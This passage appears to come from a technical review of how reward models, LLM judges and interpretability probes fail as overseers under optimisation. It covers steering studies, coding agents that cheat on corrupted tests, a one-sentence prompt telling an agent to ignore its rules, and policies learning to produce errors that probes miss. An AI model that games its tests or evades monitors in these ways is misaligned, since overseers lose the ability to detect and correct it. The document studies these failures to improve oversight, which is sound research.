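After allowing for differences such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

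A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is judging marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how a judge's scores depend on its similarity to the model it judges. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Across nine judges, similarity and score had an average correlation of 0.84. After allowing for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a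 larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models. But they found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, so there is little reason to expect newer judges to be more independent.

A team can measure how independent its two models are by correlating their errors on a sample of answers whose true scores come from people or an answer key. The sample should include answers the reward model selected, since the two models may share errors only on those. A judge that uses different evidence is more likely to make different mistakes. On the programming tasks where Gui and colleagues found failures, the judge could run the code instead of reading it.

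### What ensembles can fix

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. If each of $k$ models has an error variance of 1 and any two have errors with correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves $\rho$ itself untouched. With 16 answers per prompt, as in the worked example, the winners compare as follows:

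| Reward models | Winner's true quality | Winner's reported score |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Five, independent errors | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| Five, $\rho=0.6$ | 1.36 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited number, $\rho=0.6$ | 1.40 | 2.23 |

Using five reward models with independent errors improves the selection and removes about three quarters of the overstatement. If the errors are correlated at $\rho=0.6$, even an unlimited number of models removes only about a third of it.

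*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking when the models are unbiased. It also notes that teams often fine-tune the members of an ensemble from the same base model, which can give the members the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles with human preference data, including some whose members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The ensembles reduced reward hacking overall but failed to prevent several specific hacks.

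Some teams treat disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble as a warning sign. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a correlation of $\rho=0.6$, the part they share has a standard deviation of 0.77 and the part that differs between models has a standard deviation of 0.63. Disagreement reflects only the part that differs, so the models can give nearly identical scores that are all well above the answer's true quality.

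## Editing hidden states with a learned reward function

Editing hidden states can raise the score without changing the text, because the edit changes the scorer's input. Best-of-n avoids this risk because the same text always gets the same score.

### Training the value function and steering with it

In RE-Control, the editing method of Kong and colleagues, the value function $V$ learns to predict the reward model's score from ordinary, unsteered answers. At the last token its training target is the score $r$, and at each earlier token the target is its own prediction one token later:

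$$V(s_t)\rightarrow V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s_T)\rightarrow r.$$

$V$ is trained by bootstrapping, as in Q-learning, but without a maximum over actions. The policy samples the next token, so training doesn't favour tokens that $V$ overrates. That bias can enter later, when the gradient moves the hidden state towards states that $V$ overrates. A critic's errors affect an actor in a similar way.

Kong and colleagues train $V$ only once, so its predictions are based on the unsteered policy writing the rest of the answer, and it is never trained on the states that editing produces.

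The experiments edit only the last layer, where an edit can affect the output only by changing the next token's probabilities. Suppose the policy gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%. An edit that multiplies the second word's odds by 2.7 raises its probability to about 2.7%. The value function's output has gone up, but the policy will still write the first word about 97% of the time.

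*Pref-CTRL* adds two terms to the loss. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ as the final hidden states of the preferred and rejected answers and $s$ as that of the policy's own answer, they are

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(V(s^+)-V(s^-)\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl(V(s)-V(s^+)\bigr)^2.$$

The margin term on the left has the same form as the usual reward-model loss and trains $V$ to rank the two answers. The regulariser on the right discourages over-optimisation by keeping the value of the policy's own answer close to that of the preferred answer.

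### Results reported by the training reward model

Each paper reports an average reward from the same reward model whose scores trained its value function. Both also report win rates from outside judges, which compare each answer with the one people preferred in the dataset. Kong and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and *Pref-CTRL* used three language models. Two other measures, diversity of wording and coherence with the prompt, don't depend on the reward model.

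The method with the higher average reward sometimes has the lower win rate. With the Falcon-7B model, Kong and colleagues found that editing hidden states raised the average reward only from 3.44 to 3.51, but raised the win rate from 42% to 58%. A rival method, which uses a trained scorer to adjust the choice of each token, reached an average reward of 4.40 but a win rate of only 50%. They suggest that the rival method may have over-optimised the reward.

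The size of a gain in reward can also be misleading. Kong and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B on a dataset of Reddit questions. Editing raised the average reward by 0.30 and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 18 points. Adding instructions to the prompt raised the average reward by 0.85 but the win rate by only 16 points.

*Pref-CTRL* reports a similar disagreement on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The table gives its results for Vicuna-7B. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy's weights on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

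| Method | Average reward | Win rate, Llama judge | Win rate, DeepSeek judge | Win rate, GPT-5.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control | −5.408 | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| Pref-CTRL, margin term only | −5.358 | 80.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
| Pref-CTRL, both terms | −5.288 | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% |
| DPO | −5.591 | 85.1% | 89.0% | 81.2% |

Adding only the margin term raised the average reward but lowered the win rate with all three judges. DPO had the lowest average reward but the highest win rates, so a team with only the training reward model would have ranked it last. The average reward is still somewhat informative, since the version with both terms improved on RE-Control according to all three judges. The outside judges aren't fully independent of one another, because the DeepSeek judge is a version of Llama and models from the same family tend to share mistakes.

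Kong and colleagues also used the reward model to help choose how strongly to edit. They picked the step size and number of steps that gave the highest sum of diversity, coherence and average reward on 1,000 separate prompts. Including diversity and coherence was important because, as the number of steps increased, both dropped to nearly zero while the average reward rose, fell and rose again. The reward model scored finished text in this test, so the edits can't have caused the second rise by directly changing its input. They had moved the policy towards text that the reward model scored too highly.

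Kong and colleagues used only GPT-4 to judge answers to harmful questions unlike those in the training data, because they expected the reward model to be inaccurate on them. The reward model may also be inaccurate on familiar questions when editing is strong, because strong editing produces answers unlike those it was trained on.

### Reading along the direction of the edit

The simplest case is a probe that reads $p=w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ is a vector of length 1. The gradient of this reading is $w$, so steering by the gradient means adding a multiple of $w$. Adding $3w$ gives

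$$w\cdot(h+3w)=w\cdot h+3,$$

so the reading rises by exactly 3, whatever the text then says.

Suppose a truthfulness probe gives true answers an average reading of 2 and false answers an average of −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and raises an alarm below 0. If the edit doesn't change a single word, the results are:

| Edit | False answers that escape the alarm | True–false pairs ranked correctly |
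|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| $3w$ added to every state | 84% | 99.8% |
| $3w$ added only for false answers | 84% | 76% |

Shifting all the readings by the same amount makes the alarm unreliable but doesn't change how the answers rank. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the readings, while an alarm needs a fixed threshold. If the system edits some answers more than others, such as by steering only those with low readings, the ranking also becomes less accurate.

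A team might hope to avoid the problem by steering along one direction and reading along another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that different directions work best for steering and reading. They tested three models on truthfulness and sentiment, and compared directions at strengths that caused equal disturbance to the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best direction for steering was consistently closer to the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of texts with the property minus the average of texts without it. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

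But a different probe direction gives less protection than it may appear to. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the two averages. Adding the whole mean difference to a typical state without the property gives

$$w\cdot\bigl(\mu_0+(\mu_1-\mu_0)\bigr)=w\cdot\mu_1.$$

After the edit, any linear probe at the edited layer gives the average false answer the same reading as the average true one. The edit raises the reading less for a probe at a wide angle to the steering vector, but the gap between that probe's average readings of true and false answers is proportionally smaller.

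The same edit may change the text very unevenly. Sadeghi and Becker also steered their models towards "unknown" on factual questions, to make them admit ignorance instead of giving wrong answers. They called a wrong answer confident if the model repeated it in at least four of five samples, and uncertain if it appeared in at most two. Steering turned an additional 18–44% of the uncertain errors into admissions of ignorance, depending on the model, but only 2–5% of the confident ones. The size of the edit depended only on the length of the hidden state, so the reading of a probe applied just after the edit would have moved by a similar amount in both groups. For nearly all the confident errors, the probe's reading would have changed while the model still gave the same wrong answer.

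*Steering Awareness* (2025) gives a formula for how visible such an edit is. If hidden states vary normally with covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear detector of an added vector $\alpha v$ has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

If hidden states have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and $v$ has length 1, an edit of strength 3 moves the detector's reading by three standard deviations. If the states vary half as much along $v$, the same edit moves the reading by six standard deviations. A probe similar to this detector would partly measure the edit itself.

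### Caps and alarms

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used probe directions both to detect cheating by a coding agent and to prevent it. They compared two main ways of editing a hidden state along a direction $v$ of length 1. If $p=v\cdot h$ is the reading before the edit and $p'$ the reading after it, then

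$$\text{addition: } p'=p+s, \qquad \text{cap: } p'=\min(p,\tau).$$

Addition moves every token by the same amount $s$. A cap changes only tokens whose reading exceeds the threshold $\tau$, removing just enough of $v$ to bring the reading down to $\tau$. Similarly, a floor raises any reading below $\tau$ to $\tau$.

Suppose high readings indicate cheating, and three tokens have readings of −12, −6 and 5. A cap of −8 changes these to −12, −8 and −8. An alarm set at −5 would have fired for the last token before the cap, but now it can never fire, however high the original reading. An alarm set at −10 still fires for the last two tokens, but their readings no longer show that the third token was far worse than the second.

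In the unsteered runs, Meek and colleagues found that the highest reading over a stretch of reasoning predicted a cheating edit to the code better than the average reading did. That finding led them to try caps, which remove those peaks. A monitor that reads the capped state therefore loses the better predictor.

### Where to take the reading

To correct for the cap, a team can simply log $p$, which the software has to compute before applying the cap, and base its alarm on that value. For addition, the team can subtract the known $s$, as the Kalman filter subtracted the known effect of the heating.

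In a standard language model, each layer uses the previous layer's output for the current token and earlier ones. An edit to the output of layer 20 therefore affects layer 21 and above. It can affect layer 20 at later tokens only through the words the policy writes. So if the team edits only one layer, a reading taken there just before each edit matches the reading from an unedited copy of the model given the same text.

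| Where the team takes the reading | Direct effect of the edit | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Edited layer, after the edit | Shifts or caps the reading | A change may reflect only the edit |
| Edited layer, before the edit | None | The probe may misjudge steered text |
| Later layer | Carries forward | The size of the effect is hard to predict |
| Finished text, unedited copy | None | The probe may misjudge steered text |
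| Finished text, different model | None | The two models may share errors |

Moving the probe to a later layer doesn't solve the problem. Sadeghi and Becker describe the hidden state as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every block so far. An edit at layer 20 is still part of the sum at layer 30, unless the blocks in between cancel it. The edit also changes what those blocks output, so the team can't remove its full effect just by subtracting $s$.

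Rereading the finished text with an unedited copy removes the edit's direct effect at every layer, but it needs another pass through the model. It can also miss information, because the copy's hidden states contain what the copy computes from the text, which may differ from what the edited model computed above the edited layer. If a probe is meant to detect a plan that the text doesn't reveal, the team may still need to read the edited model's later layers, despite the difficulty of interpreting them.

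A different model could also do the rereading. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the hidden states of two models on neutral text, then used it to transfer probes from one to the other. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. These tests used ordinary text, so they don't show how well the probes would work on steered answers. A transferred probe may also reproduce mistakes in the labels used to train the original.

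Changing the point at which a probe reads does not correct its errors about the text itself. In Kong and colleagues' test with too many steps, the reward model scored finished answers and still gave higher scores to a policy whose output had broken down.

### Latent Reward Steering

In *Latent Reward Steering*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied reward-guided editing to step-by-step reasoning, where results can be checked against answer keys. Their main policy was Open-Reasoner-7B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a code with few active entries, to turn each hidden state at layer 20 into ten numbers, $z$.

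They trained a small reward model $R$ on these codes to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Every position in a reasoning trace received the same label, so a sound early step counted as wrong if the policy made a mistake later. During generation, they changed the code by one or more steps of fixed length:

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla R(z)}{\lVert\nabla R(z)\rVert+\varepsilon}.$$

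The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The autoencoder's decoder then translated the change in $z$ into a change in the hidden state.

A gate decided when to edit. On most benchmarks it allowed an edit if the reward model's output was below 0.9, or if the policy had given its most likely previous token a probability below 0.72. In an efficiency test on 200 problems, this meant editing about 28% of tokens, and each problem took 1.35 times as long. The table gives the share of correct answers:

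| Benchmark | No steering | Steering without the gate | Steering with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME25 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 32.3% | 30.8% | 39.4% |
| AMC23 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| IneqMath (inequalities) | 46.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Gated steering improved accuracy on all six benchmarks, though on AMC23 it scored below the 65% achieved by putting five worked examples in the prompt. Without the gate, steering lowered accuracy on AMC23 and GPQA-Diamond. With a smaller policy of 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. Even with the gate, steering made a correct answer wrong in 7.8% of 398 matched pairs of traces, while it corrected a wrong answer in 17.3%.

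On AIME24, accuracy peaked at a moderate edit strength and declined with stronger edits. The gradient always points towards a higher output from $R$, so a team without answer keys would have little basis for choosing the strength.

The individual figures are uncertain because some benchmarks are small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the rise from 16.7% to 26.7% is a rise from five correct answers to eight. Li and colleagues also used different settings for each benchmark. They limited the length of the edits to 0.59 on AIME24 and 3.96 on AIME25, although these are consecutive years of the same competition. If they chose the settings by accuracy on the test problems, selection bias would account for part of the gain. With 30 problems the standard error is about 7 points, so the best of ten equally good settings would score about 10 points too high if their errors were independent. Errors on the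 same problems are correlated, which makes the bias smaller. The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, is also harder to attribute to luck.

This evidence is much stronger than a higher average reward would be, because no edit can influence the answer keys. However, the keys can only be used to check the final answer. Li and colleagues point out that in one inequality problem, the steered policy chose the correct relation but gave an invalid proof.

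They also tested the reward model as a judge. It generally scored correct traces higher than incorrect ones, with the clearest separation on AMC23 and the two AIME sets. But they didn't compare the separation in steered traces with that in unsteered traces, so we can't tell whether steering made the judge less reliable.

During steered runs, the gate opened an average of 924 times per problem when the final answer was wrong and 526 times when it was right. The gate uses the reward measured before the edit, so this difference might mean that that reward remained informative. But the gate also responds to low confidence, and wrong answers may have been longer. If they were about 1.8 times as long, length alone would explain the difference.

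### Steering a coding agent away from cheating

Meek and colleagues tested their edits on Qwen3.5-27B, working as a coding agent on problems with deliberately corrupted tests. No correct program can pass those tests, so a pass reveals cheating without the need for a learned judge. They built one direction, $u$, from the difference between reasoning in which the agent planned to cheat and reasoning in which it declined. They also trained other vectors directly to make sentences that refuse to cheat more likely. Each setting had 60 runs on the corrupted problems and 60 on the original ones:

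| Steering | Successful cheating | Honest submission | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap along $u$ at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap along $u$ at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Addition of −6 along $u$ | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Addition of 16 along a trained vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |

The fall in cheating is large and appears in nearly every setting. The rise in solved problems from 75% to 82% is much less certain, because 82% is tied for the best result among 21 settings and each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

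A different language model, GLM-5, judged whether submissions were honest. GLM-5 had also labelled the reasoning that Meek and colleagues used to build their directions, so any errors in how it identifies cheating could affect both the steering and the honesty judgements. Its labels agreed fairly well with human ones, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.78. The cheating and solve rates on the coding problems don't depend on GLM-5's judgements.

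A second test, on writing tasks that invited the model to game a stated metric, lacked that safeguard. GLM-5 also judged the cheating in this test. One trained vector lowered the cheating rate from 42% to 6%, but the share of empty, unfinished or repetitive answers rose from 4% to 11%.

Besides cheating, the direction $u$ may partly measure how close the agent is to finishing, with lower readings when it is about to stop. Reasoning in which the agent declined to cheat often came just before it submitted its work, so steering away from cheating also pushed it towards finishing.

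Written rules in the prompt worked about as well as most of the edits, without directly changing the hidden states. They were easier to undo, though. Adding one sentence that told the agent to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests reversed most of the improvement. Meek and colleagues didn't report the same attack on the edited versions.

### The missing comparison

None of these four papers measures whether the score used for steering is less accurate on steered outputs than on unsteered outputs of the same true quality. Matching for quality is necessary because steering changes which mistakes remain. If steering fixes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, the score will look less accurate on steered outputs even if it detects each kind of error as well as before.

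Li and colleagues' matched traces would be a good place to start testing how steering affects the reward model's judgments. The steered and unsteered answers were both right in 27.4% of the 398 pairs (about 109 problems) and both wrong in 47.5% (about 189). Using these pairs, one could compare how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one with and without steering, on the same problems in both conditions. If the true rate were around 80%, each estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 10 points would be detectable. Comparing the average score of the wrong answers in the two conditions would test whether steering had inflated the scores.

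Taking each reading before and after the edit would help identify why the judge is less accurate. If it is accurate before the edit but not after, the problem is with its input, and the team can avoid that problem by using the earlier reading. If it is also less accurate before the edit, it misjudges the steered text, and the team needs another judge or new labels.

The same experiment is harder for the coding agent, because the most effective settings left no successful cheating for a monitor to detect. With the weakest cap, 0, the agent cheated in 10% of runs (six of 60). Testing the monitor properly would take many more runs at that strength, and each one can take hours.

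## Training on probes and then monitoring with them

Training on a probe's scores changes the policy's weights, whereas an edit to a hidden state lasts only while the software applies it. Whatever the policy learned in order to score well is therefore still there when a team later uses the same probe as a monitor. The policy may have learned to write better text. It may also have learned to get incorrect scores from the probe, either by writing different text or by producing different hidden states for the same text.

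In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on probes and then kept using those probes to check and select its output. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and they wanted to reduce its hallucinations, meaning false claims stated as fact.

### Two probes for monitoring and two for reward

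The first monitoring probe marks where each factual claim, such as a name or a date, begins and ends. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is 0.7 or higher, the software shows the policy the claim in a separate context and asks the policy to keep, correct or retract it. One reward probe then estimates the probability that a correction is right, and the other does the same for retractions.

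All four probes were trained to match the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. Gemini split Gemma's answers to about 21,000 prompts into 5 million claims, checked them by web search, and found 23% false. It also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims. On separate validation data, the second monitoring probe scored a false claim higher than a true one about 94% of the time.

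Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,000.

If $p$ is the reward probe's estimate, the policy earns

$$r_{\text{correct}}=\operatorname{clip}(p), \qquad r_{\text{retract}}=0.65\,\operatorname{clip}(p-\lambda),$$

where clip keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. Untrained Gemma also checks each response, which earns nothing if it is vague and −0.2 if it is unreadable.

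The penalty was needed because retracting a claim is easier than fixing it. By step 60, the policy was successfully retracting 50% of correctly flagged claims, up from 13%, and fixing under 3%, down from 4%. When training ended at step 360, it was retracting 36% and fixing 17%.

### Readings from a frozen copy

During training, the probes don't read the policy's own hidden states. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the policy's text, and the probes read that copy. If $h_0(x,y)$ stands for the copy's hidden states on prompt $x$ and response $y$, the probe's estimate is

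$$p=f\bigl(h_0(x,y)\bigr),$$

which depends only on the text. A policy that changed its hidden states without changing its words would gain nothing. Rereading edited text with an unedited copy, as described in the previous section, works in the same way.

A probe on a frozen copy is effectively an ordinary reward model, since a fixed network processes finished text and a small trained part turns the hidden states into a score. Selection bias and distribution shift therefore still apply, and the policy can drift towards corrections that the probe scores too highly.

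Training took 360 steps, each with 32 responses to each of 1,024 flagged claims. After training, the probes read the policy's own hidden states, so a team doesn't have to run a second copy of Gemma alongside the policy. This stage also adds best-of-32 selection using the reward probes. The policy writes 32 responses to a flagged claim, a majority vote decides whether to keep, correct or retract the claim, and the relevant probe picks the highest-scoring response of the winning type.

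### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% fall in hallucinations on 999 test prompts. These are the averages over three random seeds (a seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices):

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with its corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
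| Same, after subtracting the claims it fixed or retracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points of the reduction in false claims come from a change in what the policy writes unaided. The largest part comes from inserting corrections into the answer, after which the policy makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. Much of that effect needs no training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, reports that the effect was 24.9% for the original model with the same monitoring. Including the claims it fixed or retracted, the original model's total reduction was about 31%.

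Training on the probes raised this to about 57%, and best-of-32 added only about one more percentage point. Ordinary supervised training on the responses that Gemini had graded reached 39%, on a single seed. Inserting corrections also made the policy contradict itself in about 3% of answers, for instance by denying that it had heard of the court case it was discussing.

### Do the reward probes still work?

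The main evidence is a comparison of two ways to choose among the trained policy's 32 responses. When the reward probes read the policy's own hidden states, the chosen responses fixed 22.9% of the correctly flagged claims and retracted 32.4%. When the probes read the frozen original, the figures were 22.7% and 32.7%. The paper describes this as a test on a single seed, but its full results list three, and neither rate differs between the two methods by much more than half a percentage point in any of them.

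This comparison is less demanding than it looks. After training, a single response fixes or retracts 52% of correctly flagged claims, and the best of 32 fixes or retracts 55%. Even if the probes had lost all their information when applied to the policy's hidden states, the success rate would have fallen by only about 3 points. The close match is good evidence that the probes remain useful there, but losing a fifth of their usefulness would have lowered the success rate by only about half a point.

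Selection had a much bigger effect before training, when it raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. Part of that gain came from the majority vote, since choosing by Gemma's own written grades after the same vote reached 22%. The smaller gain after training may be harmless, because the responses were better by then and differed less in quality. But a probe that had become worse at ranking, as the selecting model did in the earlier example with 16 answers, would also produce a smaller gain.

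The comparison could also miss that the policy had learned to write corrections that the probe overrates, because both sets of readings come from the same text and would probably both be too high. One could check for this by measuring how closely the reward probes' scores match Gemini's grades on the original policy's responses and on the trained policy's. Prasad and colleagues don't report this check, although Gemini had already graded responses from both policies.

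The monitoring probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% after, while false alarms rose from about 1.2 to 1.3 per answer. In both cases the probes read the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, so the result covers changes in both the text and the hidden states.

The monitoring probes were tested under easier conditions, since the policy was never rewarded for staying below their alarm threshold. Even so, the false claims they catch became 12% rarer, while those they miss became only about 7% rarer. The missed claims may be harder to unlearn, but if the gap widened with more training, the probes would gradually catch a smaller share of the policy's false claims.

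### True claims that the policy gave up

The reward probes were trained only on responses to claims that Gemini had labeled false, so they had no examples of true claims flagged by mistake. The policy also received no reward for keeping a claim, but at least a small reward for any clear and specific correction or retraction. Before training, the policy kept 37% of the true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake, but after training it kept almost none.

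A reward probe can't detect this problem, because it grades a needless correction as if the claim had been false. The problem appears in Prasad and colleagues' results only because Gemini checked the original claims by web search. The loss was small, about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for it. But about 88% of the monitor's alarms were correct in the runs without inserted corrections, and the same policy would give up many more true claims with a monitor that raised more false alarms.

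### One grader from start to finish

Gemini labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, using the same prompts and tools for both. The final grading still checks the probes, because it would count a correction as a failure if Gemini rejected it, even if a probe had rewarded it.

If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of correction, the probes learn to reward it, the policy learns to write it, and Gemini then counts it as a success. This is an extreme case of correlated judges, because the two judges are the same model. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of the labels are consistent with one another by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate.

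Some simpler explanations for the improvement are unlikely. The trained policy makes about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement didn't come just from making fewer claims. It scores about the same on standard benchmarks with their own answer keys, apart from a 2-point drop on one test of general knowledge, but those benchmarks don't measure whether long answers are true. The most useful addition would be a human check of a few hundred corrections from before training and a few hundred from after, with the checkers not told which were which.

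### Putting the probe in the loss

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of training a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, on a probe. They used a text classifier to label the model's replies to toxic comments as toxic or not, then trained linear probes to predict those labels from its hidden states.

In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty discouraged toxic hidden states:

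$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,p(h_\theta).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $h_\theta$ is the hidden state of the model being trained, with weights $\theta$. The probe is frozen, but the gradient passes through it, so each update moves the hidden states directly towards a lower probe reading.

The second method was DPO. The original model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe's only role was to pick the least and most toxic as a training pair. No gradient passed through the probe. Wehner and Fritz then tested the probes they had trained on, held-out probes that they had kept out of training, and new probes that they trained afterwards on the changed model. The last three columns give the share of toxic–harmless pairs that each kind of probe ranked correctly:

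| Training | Toxic replies | Trained-on probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 86.6% | 77.0% |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

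Fine-tuning with a probe lowered the trained-on probe's accuracy by 3.2 points and the held-out probes' accuracy by 1 point, compared with fine-tuning without one. Retrained probes did slightly better with the probe penalty than without it, so the model still represented toxicity in a way that a new linear probe could detect.

These figures measure only ranking. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered all the readings but left their order mostly intact, so an alarm with the old threshold would miss more toxic replies. As with edits along a probe direction, a team would have to reset the threshold with new labels. The penalty also did little to change behaviour. The toxicity rate fell from 38% to 35%, a difference of three replies across 100 prompts.

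The DPO results look surprising because training on the text classifier seems to have damaged the probes more than training on the probes themselves. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on a probe's choices gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probe reads. Another explanation is that the classifier had become less accurate. They evaluated the probes against its labels, and in that run they had also used it to choose the training pairs. If the model had learned to write toxic replies that the classifier missed, a probe that correctly flagged them would have been scored as wrong.

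The same overlap makes the lowest toxicity rate in the table, 11%, the least trustworthy, because the classifier was scoring a model trained on the classifier's own choices. The study was small, with one run per setting, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy.

### What a policy gradient leaves out

The two studies differ in whether training can change hidden states by going through the probe. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ writes the text $y$, and suppose the reward $R$ is a probe's reading of the policy's own hidden states $h_\theta(y)$. The gradient of the average reward then has two terms:

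$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E\bigl[R(h_\theta(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla_\theta R(h_\theta(y))\bigr].$$

The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second raises the reading for a given text by changing the hidden states. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, treat the reward as a plain number and compute only the first term. With a frozen copy, the second term is zero because the reward doesn't depend on $\theta$ once the text is fixed. Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning penalty, by contrast, passes a gradient through the probe.

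Goodfire uses this argument to claim that the policy learns to produce text that scores well rather than hidden states that fool the probes. The argument is correct about the gradient, but it doesn't guarantee that the later monitor will work, because every update to the weights changes the hidden states as a side effect. These changes don't affect the reward, which is computed from the frozen copy, but they can affect a monitor that reads the trained policy.

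A more serious objection is that the first term is enough to favour errors that the probe misses. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are true, 59% are false and caught by the probe, and 1% are false and missed. True answers and missed errors earn the same reward, so if training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, true answers stay 40 times as common as missed errors. Once training has eliminated the caught errors, 97.6% of answers are true.

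Now suppose true answers start at only 0.1%, perhaps because the questions are very hard, and missed errors again start at 1%. The same training with the same probe ends with missed errors in 91% of answers. In both cases the probe no longer raises any alarms, so the team can't tell from its readings which outcome occurred. If missed errors scored even slightly higher than true answers, they would eventually make up almost all answers in either case.

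By this reasoning, Prasad and colleagues chose a favourable task. A policy that doesn't know a date can always admit it, so good responses are easy to find. They may be harder to find in other tasks. Taufeeque and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that training on a deception probe produced honest policies under some settings but not others.

In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking by ariaw and colleagues, a model trained on programming problems with access to the code that graded it. A penalty based on a probe eliminated reward hacking in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A ground-truth monitor with errors added to reduce its accuracy to 90% did worse, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a probe works as a training signal. A minority of runs also showed signs of evasion.

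### The dispute over training on model internals

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output. They need the tools that read its reasoning or hidden states to detect misbehavior, and training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them.

*Features as Rewards* is hard to place on either side of his line. Its reward is a function of the final text, which he allows, but a probe computes it, and the same probe then selects the policy's output. Goodfire answers with an empirical result, which it calls a first data point. It reports that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The small change in the monitoring probes' accuracy is consistent with this, but 360 steps on one task are weak evidence about much longer training.

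Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Mowshowitz about the obvious ways of doing this with language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues for studying a different design, modelled on the brain. A detector would read the system's beliefs, and the resulting reward would change only the system's desires, so training would have no direct way to disguise the beliefs. In a later correction, he raised the objection from the last section. If a deceptive plan happens to occur and the detector misses it, the reward will still reinforce that plan.

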